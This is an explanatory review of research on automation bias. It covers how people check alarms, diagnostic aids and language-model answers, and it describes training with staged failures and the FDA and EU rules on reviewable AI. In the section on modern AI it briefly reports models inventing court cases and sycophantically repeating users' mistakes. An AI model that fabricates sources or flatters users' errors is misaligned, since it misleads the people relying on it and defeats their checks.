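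Schuler's own experiment tested this with 78 students and an aid with a positive predictive value of 0.67 and a negative predictive value of 0.75. One group knew nothing about the aid's accuracy in advance, one saw the predictive values as percentages, and one saw them as frequencies (for example, 40 of 60 alarms were true). All the students learned after each trial whether they had been right.

The informed students seemed to adapt a little sooner. In the third quarter of the trials, the informed groups followed 56% to 57% of alarms without checking, compared with 48% in the uninformed group. By the last quarter, all three groups were between 55% and 57%. Their total scores did not differ significantly at any stage. Schuler took the uninformed group's data from an earlier experiment, which weakens the comparison.

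An earlier study gave some reason to expect frequencies to work better than percentages. In that 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, which Schuler cites, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a positive test was to be correct. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given frequencies. But Schuler's students didn't have to work anything out, because both formats stated the predictive values directly.

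In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students in the frequency group accepted nearly every silence, compared with 5 in the percentage group and 4 in the uninformed group. Schuler reports a highly significant difference, but the test adds up the counts from all four quarters, so it counts each student four times. In the last quarter alone, a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

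Telling users a system's error rate may not improve their performance, because the best response also depends on the consequences of errors and checks. Students who knew that 67% of alarms were true still had to discover that a check lost them more points in the tracking task than it could gain them in the search. Telling them to follow every alarm without checking would probably have raised their scores more than telling them the percentage did. The volunteers in the chemical-plant experiments also knew how many errors to expect, but many still made checks that weren't worth the time.

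Disclosure had a clearer benefit in an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009), which Schuler summarises. Participants decided whether a target was a friend or an enemy, either alone or with a combat identification aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always correct when it reported a friend. Otherwise it reported the target as unknown, which could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Participants who knew the aid's positive predictive value (PPV) relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

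Users could not infer from the word "unknown" how often the target was an enemy, so telling them the PPV gave them new information. They still needed to weigh the consequences of firing. If two-thirds of unknown targets are enemies, firing on the label alone makes sense only if shooting the wrong person is less than twice as bad as letting an enemy go. If 80% are enemies, it must be less than four times as bad. A soldier who thinks killing a comrade is more than four times as bad should not fire without further evidence in either case, even if they know the PPV.

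In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researcher Jamieson argues that such an aid doesn't have to be perfect if a person still pulls the trigger and understands its pitfalls. Jamieson would rather explain what the reliability figure means than try to make the aid perfect. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports explaining the figure, but it can't show that explanation can replace accuracy, because a user who understands a PPV of 0.67 still can't tell which third of the reports are wrong without looking at the target.

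Other studies that told people how reliable an aid was had mixed results. Schuler describes a flight simulation by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) in which telling people an aid's hit rate did not improve their performance. This fits the drone experiment, where hit and correct-rejection rates were the least useful format. Schuler also cites several studies in which people used an aid more appropriately when they knew its overall reliability. Knowing this probably helps most when the aid's alarms and silences are about equally trustworthy.

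How people respond to a known error rate also depends on whether they can check individual cases. Schuler summarises an analysis by Bliss (2003) of seven earlier studies, which compared participants who knew only the alarms' overall reliability with participants who could validate each alarm. Those who could not validate alarms were much more likely to respond to all of them. Some participants ignored every alarm when overall reliability was 50% or less.

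A stated error rate can also be wrong, for instance because an aid performs worse in service than in the maker's tests. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when its true reliability was 75%. Participants used it over two or four days to dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse while also matching bar codes. According to Schuler, the false statements did not affect how often people followed the aid's alarms or accepted the absence of an alarm. This suggests that an honest mistake in a manual may do little harm, but also that a correct figure may have little influence once people have their own experience of the aid.

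Drivers of automated cars may watch the road less if they are told a reliability figure that raises their trust. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined how a system's reliability and the way it is presented affect trust in automated driving, and found that trust and awareness of the situation were negatively correlated. This is a reason to measure what drivers notice as well as how they rate the system, though it doesn't show that trust reduced their awareness.

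### Being told why the aid fails

Explaining why an automated aid might err can make people trust it more than they should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with an automated aid that indicated whether a soldier was there. Students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

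People who see an aid make an obvious error may conclude that it is no good, unless they have an explanation that makes the error look like an understandable exception. This is useful if the aid is better than the user, because it keeps people from abandoning a good aid after a few mistakes. But if the aid is worse than the user, the explanation leads people to excuse errors that should have put them off using it.

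To improve decisions in particular cases, an explanation has to help people recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong. In the earlier fog example, 24 of 56 alarms are false and 20 of those false alarms occur in fog. Suppose that the user can't check the raw data and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm:

| What the user knows | Best policy | Errors in 56 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The aid sometimes makes mistakes | Follow every alarm, if most seem true | 24 |
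| 57% of alarms are true | Follow every alarm | 24 |
| Fog causes false alarms, but the user can't see the weather | Follow every alarm | 24 |
| Fog causes false alarms, and the user can see the weather | Ignore alarms in fog | 6 |

The six remaining errors are believing four false alarms in clear weather and dismissing two true alarms in fog. In this example, the explanation prevents three-quarters of the errors if the user can see the weather and none if they can't.

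This may be why people in Pharmer and colleagues' collision-avoidance experiment did better when they knew in advance which features of the situation the aid used. A general warning, such as the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulation, does not provide this kind of knowledge, because it appears just as often when the aid is right.

### Practising with failures

Trainees may not see a single failure during ordinary practice. If an aid is right in 99% of cases, someone who practises on 50 typical cases has about a 60% chance of never seeing it go wrong. They would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Trainers who want people to experience failures therefore have to stage them.

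In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared trainees who saw staged failures of a diagnostic aid with trainees who were only warned that it could fail. They used an earlier version of the spacecraft life-support simulation that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch later used to track what people checked. The 24 engineering students (23 in the analysis) first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, which raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

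The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid then handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. That second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had done, so they were bound to learn of the misses.

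Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two staged misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
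| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The researchers explicitly warned the students that same day, but most were still unprepared for the first miss. Seeing two misses in training made a large difference. The groups were small, so the first-miss percentages represent about 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

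By the second miss, the groups were almost equal, probably because the warned students had learned from the first miss what the others had already learned in training. Staged failures may therefore teach people nothing they wouldn't learn from a real one, but they let people learn it when nobody can get hurt.

It is less clear how the training worked. The trained students opened more readings while the aid was silent, which is consistent with no longer assuming that silence meant nothing was wrong. But across both groups, people who caught the aid's first miss had not monitored the system significantly more than people who overlooked it. Perhaps the trained students also became better at recognising the signs of a fault.

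The aid gave its wrong diagnosis last, after missing two faults in the same session. About 17 of the 23 students still followed that diagnosis, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. On earlier faults, the groups had opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of them, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

An earlier 2006 experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, tested the reverse. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail. But they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function that had failed.

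Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. They also point out that trusting each function separately is desirable, because well-calibrated trust depends on what is being trusted. In their experiment, the aid's diagnoses had all been correct until the last one, so someone who judged each function by its record had reason to distrust the aid when it was silent, but no new reason to distrust its diagnoses. The lack of transfer is a safety problem, but it isn't a sign that people learned badly.

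### A first failure and a second

The 88-student experiment on wrong diagnoses, described earlier for what people saw before they accepted one, also compared people meeting their first failure with people meeting their second. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), report this comparison. All the students had heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many people accepted this final diagnosis:

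| Correct diagnoses just before it | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the system fail once beforehand reduced the share of people who accepted the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to about 5%. It also made people check more. Over the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

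The early failure sharply lowered trust ratings, which recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. But even as trust recovered, checking stayed at its higher level, and people still checked almost everything. A trainer who looked only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

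The error results are less reassuring about how long the protection lasts. After 5 correct diagnoses, the early failure seemed to make a clear difference (0 errors instead of 6). After 20, the groups differed by only one person. With 22 people in each group, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, and the lasting increase in checking suggests that some protection remained. But the results are also compatible with an effect that had largely disappeared within two hours.

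### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments with staged failures, which Manzey also co-authored, seem to contradict this unless "prevented" means "eliminated". Seeing the aid fail cut the share of people who overlooked a first miss from 80% to 18%, and the share who accepted a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, but it did not eliminate either error.

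The claim is literally correct, but a reduction of this size would still make training worthwhile in most workplaces. It would not justify removing other safeguards, because roughly one in five trained people still overlooked a fault that the automation had missed.

The claim is stronger for instructions than for training. Every participant in both experiments had received a warning. In one, a large majority of those with only a warning failed to notice the first miss. In the other, with 88 students, most people with only a warning caught the wrong diagnosis. The experiments differed in several ways, including the kind of failure and the time people had spent with the aid, so they don't establish how much a warning helps. To measure that, researchers would need a group with no warning, which neither experiment had.

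Practising with an aid that works gives people no reason to doubt it, which may be why simple practice does not overcome complacency. Many hours of training with the aid could therefore still leave people unprepared for its failures.

Staged failures may also do more to get people to check the readings than to help them interpret what they find. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that would have exposed it. Training could address this by having people state, before they open each reading, what it should be if the aid is right. None of these experiments tested such an exercise, but it targets the mistake some people made in the 88-student experiment when they remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal.

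### How long the lesson lasts and what it takes

These experiments tested people only soon after training. Bahner and colleagues tested them the same day, and the longest sessions in the 88-student experiment lasted about two hours. An operator at work may go months between failures. If each correct output weakens the effect of training a little, one session would not be enough, and trainers would have to stage failures repeatedly. How often is unknown, because these experiments did not test people weeks or months after training.

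Checking more also takes effort. The trained students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment opened about a third more readings per minute while the aid was silent. This was useful in a session where the aid missed 2 of 14 faults. If the same aid missed one fault in 500 at work, most of the extra checks would find nothing, and they might take attention away from other tasks.

Trainers have to exaggerate the failure rate to show any failures in a short course, which may lead people to trust the aid too little afterwards. In the ship experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, people who had seen the aid perform poorly went on underrating it after it became reliable. Those participants saw many errors over 40 ships, so one or two staged failures might reduce trust less. In the 88-student experiment, trust largely recovered after a single failure.

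Trainers could limit this side effect by staging failures and also telling trainees how rare such failures are in service. Trainees would then see what each kind of error looks like and be told how often to expect it. But the results of Barg-Walkow and Rogers suggest that people may give more weight to what they have seen than to what a trainer has told them. Bahner and colleagues combined staged failures only with a general warning, so they didn't test whether an exact figure would help.

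Most of the evidence also comes from students who were new to the task. Schuler notes research suggesting that experts are less likely to follow imperfect automation, especially when they can do the task by hand. Experts may therefore benefit less from learning to distrust the aid than from learning where it is better than they are. Staged failures alone can't teach them that, so a course for experts could include difficult cases that the aid gets right and most people get wrong, with the correct answer shown afterwards.

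## Checking and training when the aid is a modern AI system

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer almost any question in ordinary prose, which makes them harder to check than an alarm or a forecast. Users can still check many answers against raw data, such as the source a chatbot cites, the scan behind a diagnosis, or program code they can run. In experiments since 2025, people who had such evidence rejected many wrong answers but still accepted others. Training has not solved the problem either. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made worse diagnoses when a chatbot's advice contained errors.

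### How an answer differs from an alarm

Unlike an alarm, which is either true or false, a language model's answer can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The wrong parts are often as fluent and confidently worded as the rest. Some requests, such as those for relationship advice, have no agreed correct answer to check against.

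A single reliability figure is also less useful, because error rates vary with the question. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was wrong at least a third of the time on five kinds of problem, which accounted for 38% of all its errors. A user who had tried it only on other kinds would have overestimated its reliability.

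AI systems can cite sources that don't exist. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed the error. Faults in code can be harder to find, because a program may run correctly and still contain a security vulnerability.

Many systems also explain their answers, but an explanation is not raw data. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer). An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, if a hazard was missing from the chart, the aid had overlooked it. A language model's explanation isn't guaranteed to reflect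 what the model did, so it also needs to be checked.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Suppose that a task takes time D without help. Asking the AI and reading its answer takes A, checking the answer takes C, and a share p of the answers are wrong. If the check finds every error and the user then does the task alone, the average time with the AI is A + C + p × D. The AI therefore saves time only if

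C < (1 − p) × D − A

Suppose a task takes ten minutes to do unaided and one minute to ask an AI system about, and 10% of the system's answers are wrong. Asking and then checking the answer saves time on average only if the check takes less than eight minutes. Many answers can easily be checked in that time, such as a formula that is hard to find but quick to try out. A summary of a long document may take longer to check, because the user has to read most of the document to know whether the summary left out something important. By the earlier checking rule, a user may still reasonably skip the check if an error would do little harm.

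For very small tasks, asking an AI can take longer than doing the work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) identified five tasks that people completed more slowly with AI help, including naming the colour made by mixing white and black. The AI reduced mental effort on 17 of the 24 tasks in the experiment, which may be why people use it even when it doesn't save time.

The time checking takes also depends on when people do it. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who confirmed an agent's work at intermediate steps finished tasks of 8 to 16 steps about 13.5% faster than people who checked only at the end. They were about 29% faster when the error came early, 2% faster when it came in the middle, and 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was shorter because users had to review only the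 latest steps.

Better displays can also reduce the time and effort of checking. Participants using *HANSEL* (2026), a tool that presents interactive evidence for web-browsing agents' answers, reached correct answers faster and with less effort. This comparison includes only trials that ended in a correct answer, so it doesn't show whether participants caught more errors. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps users choose what to check in a long answer when they can make only five checks. Participants using it finished in an average of 22 minutes, compared with 29 with only confidence cues.

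### How often people open the evidence

Many people say they check AI output for mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to double-check, and respondents had mixed attitudes to the time this takes.

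Recorded behaviour is less reassuring. In the experiment behind *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants clicked on at least one source beside an answer only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report this figure in *Show me the evidence* and found that people checked much more when the evidence was closer at hand.

The study's 208 participants each judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw no real explanation. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to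 use the verdict or do more research.

Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. Explanations seemed to replace some of this checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Several features of the study could explain why these rates differ from the earlier click rates, including easy access to the documents and a task that was explicitly about checking facts.

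Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. About 69% of their decisions were good, meaning that they used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one, compared with 50% if they had used every verdict. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the result was due to that access. Participants could also choose "Do more research" without having to do any, whereas at work that choice would mean more work.

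Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among correct and wrong verdicts, which meant the stated percentage could not help people tell them apart. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence display helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator, but such a display can be expected to help only if it tracks the aid's real accuracy.

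Overall, people who trusted the system more followed it more often (r = 0.43) and used the evidence less (r = −0.29). Within each of the three groups, however, the paper reports a negative correlation between trust and following the system. These figures conflict with the positive overall correlation, because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the system. The three values average −0.29, which matches the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they are probably correlations with use of the evidence instead.

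Warren and colleagues first asked a few test users whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Some read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the system. People with good evidence and enough time may do the whole task themselves, which is safe but makes the aid of little use.

### The full source, excerpts or an explanation

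*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI system's answers. The 162 participants judged 15 answers that the system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three paragraphs that a search algorithm matched most closely to the answer, and one had a language model's explanation but not the article.

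| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The rates for correct and wrong answers are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they also accepted nearly all the correct ones, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

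Overall accuracy would hide the problem even more with a better AI. If 90% of the AI's answers were correct and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 92% with the explanation, 89% with the article and 84% with the paragraphs. The explanation would look like the best choice, although people using it would still miss 60% of the AI's errors. A team preparing medical data should therefore measure what share of the AI's errors its checkers catch.

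The experiment's design made explanations less likely to help. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would judge whether the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiment, where they cited specific passages and participants could open the evidence with one click.

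The paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people seemed to do better with the full article than with the paragraphs, though the difference was not statistically significant. A short excerpt may confirm one item in a list without showing that another is false.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A cited source can be on the right subject without supporting the system's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians and a system that cited medical guidelines and textbooks. Each physician first answered each of 16 questions on skin disease alone. They then saw the system's answer and the cited texts, judged whether each text supported that answer, and could change their own.

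Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one citation supported the system:

| | A citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

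Physicians were more likely to accept both good and bad advice when the cited texts appeared to support it. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians also rated the texts after seeing the system's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated the texts more generously. The figure for keeping a correct answer is based on only 23 decisions.

In the first column, where the system's answer appeared well supported, it was right in 121 of 144 decisions, so physicians had reason to follow it. Even without apparent support, it was right in 50 of 75. Physicians who adopted its answer every time would have been right in 171 of these 219 disagreements, while the actual physicians were right in 141. As in the orange-and-blue task, people lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by resisting bad advice. Always adopting the system's answer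 might still not be best for patients, because replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one may do more harm than leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems flag weak searches and show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. A physician could then focus on the citations most likely to mislead.

### Raw data in view but hard to judge

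In some tasks, the raw data is always on the screen but is hard to interpret. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people whether tutors' messages to students were examples of effective praise. The messages were the raw data. Participants judged 20 messages without AI help and 20 with each of four AI displays. The AI's labels came from GPT-4 and were right in 80% of cases.

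In this table, the figure for tutors comes before the figure for lay people:

| Display | Accuracy | Wrong when the AI's label was wrong | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and written reasoning | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlighted words | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
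| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong labels, while highlighting had no significant effect. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and people took longer with either one than without AI. No group reached the 80% accuracy it would have achieved by accepting every label.

Lay people did slightly better overall than the tutors because they followed the AI more. Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no more accurate than lay people when both worked alone. The result shows that people lose accuracy when they override an AI that is better than they are, but it is little evidence about people who are better than the AI.

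Without AI, participants were wrong on about 30% of all messages but on more than half of those the AI mislabelled. Raw data help least when the cases that mislead the AI also mislead the person checking them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Part of the fall may reflect the loss of a correct hint, but all the readers could see the mammograms for themselves, and experience protected them only partly. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence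 of humanness*, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently.

### Physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

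Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

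This training did not fully protect physicians from errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or twice as many.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up, tested help given at the moment of decision. 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

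The traffic light resembles a graded alarm, but physicians saw it together with the benchmark figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light could mislead if the other models make the same mistake as the chatbot. In this trial, the researchers planted the errors, which other models may have spotted more easily than errors the chatbot made itself.

### Teaching people where a model fails

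Teaching people about an AI's specific weaknesses could help them decide when to use it at all. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues described a model's weak areas to users, but this did not improve their accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Stringham and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different measure. Their 20 participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, took a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again.

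Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, though those without graduate training in computer science improved more.

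The lesson also caused new mistakes. On questions about global facts, correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios they fell from 64% to 12%. People seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Deciding whether a question belongs to a broad category such as "logical fallacies" takes more judgement than looking out of the window to see whether the warning in the earlier fog example applies.

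A user who correctly expects an error may still not know the right answer, which could explain why the earlier lessons did not raise accuracy. Such a user needs to consult a reliable source or another person, so this kind of training works best when the user also has the raw data.

How much a lesson can help also depends on how much the model's errors cluster. When Stringham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the school mathematics problems, only one kind of problem met their standard for a weakness worth teaching. It covered 11% of the model's errors, so even someone who learned it perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such weaknesses, so a lesson about one model may be out of date for the next.

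Unlike with alarms, a user's mistakes can influence a language model's output. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Errors in people's rankings spread to the AI's advice and made the final rankings worse. Participants then received training in writing prompts, either general or focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Afterwards the AI copied wrong rankings less directly, but the errors still spread.

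An AI answer that repeats the user's mistake is not an independent check. People who want a second opinion should probably write down their own answer first, to guard against simply accepting the AI's, but leave their own out of the prompt.

### Gaps compared with the older research

Several older findings recur with modern AI systems. Wrong advice misleads experts as well as novices, people reject good advice from systems that are more accurate than they are, and people who open the evidence can still miss an error. Most of the experiments used planted errors or fixed sets of answers, so these results depend less on the age of the model than measurements of its accuracy would.

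None of these trials tested practice with staged failures, the most promising kind of training in the older research. A suitable trial would randomly assign users to no training, a warning, or practice with wrong answers from the AI, and then measure how many new errors each group caught. Some of these errors would have to be of kinds the practice did not cover, to show whether the training helps users catch those too.

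Evidence on rare errors is also lacking. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, which frequently reminded people to be careful. Someone whose AI is wrong once in 200 answers gets far fewer reminders. The experiments were also too short to show whether people check less after months of good answers.

General warnings are common in chatbots, but little evidence supports them. Respondents to a survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred guidance to check the results. The survey measured only preferences, so finding out whether such guidance works would require a record of what people open and correct.

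Finally, a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the screen, so users may not notice the switch. The participants in the experiment that Tan and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, were watching for a decline. A new model may be better on average but worse at the one task users had learned to trust the old one to do.

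## Laws that accept fallible aids if users can check them or know their limits

US medical device law exempts some decision software if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose the systems' accuracy and limits, and to help the people who oversee them understand both. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that users must catch.

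### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which can mean that the maker needs clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

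1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
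4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Because of the ban on analysing images, access to raw data is not always enough. Software that highlights an abnormality on a scan is still a device, even though the radiologist can look at the scan. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports being cautious here, since even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

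None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, regardless of how clinicians use it.

### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
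- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

Developers can use another approach that still allows independent review. The account of testing resembles training in an aid's limits, because it can reveal groups of patients for whom the software performs poorly. The patient's own information is closer to raw data. The FDA also thinks clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues supports this, since people used a poor aid better when a chart showed which hazards the aid had counted.

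However, developers can put much of this information in the labelling, which includes documents supplied with the software, instead of on the screen. The air traffic controllers in the FAA simulation were too busy to use alerts on a second screen beside their radar display, so a busy doctor seems unlikely to open a manual during an appointment. The FDA does advise developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, and says they may need to test usability in some cases.

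### One list that qualifies and one that does not

In the guidance's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure is exempt, but software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram is not. The mammogram software reads the radiologist's report, not the image, so it meets the first criterion. Neither list is for urgent decisions.

| | Kidney failure treatments | Follow-up after a mammogram |
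|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clearly identified, such as the diagnosis and laboratory results | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis | Named practice guidelines, with information on the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, without details such as breast density or the spread of cases across sites |
| The individual patient | Shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and whether expected information was missing | Does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation |
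| Result | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

The mammogram software fails because a clinician could not tell whether its results apply to a particular patient or why it recommended an option. The software could still be the more accurate of the two.

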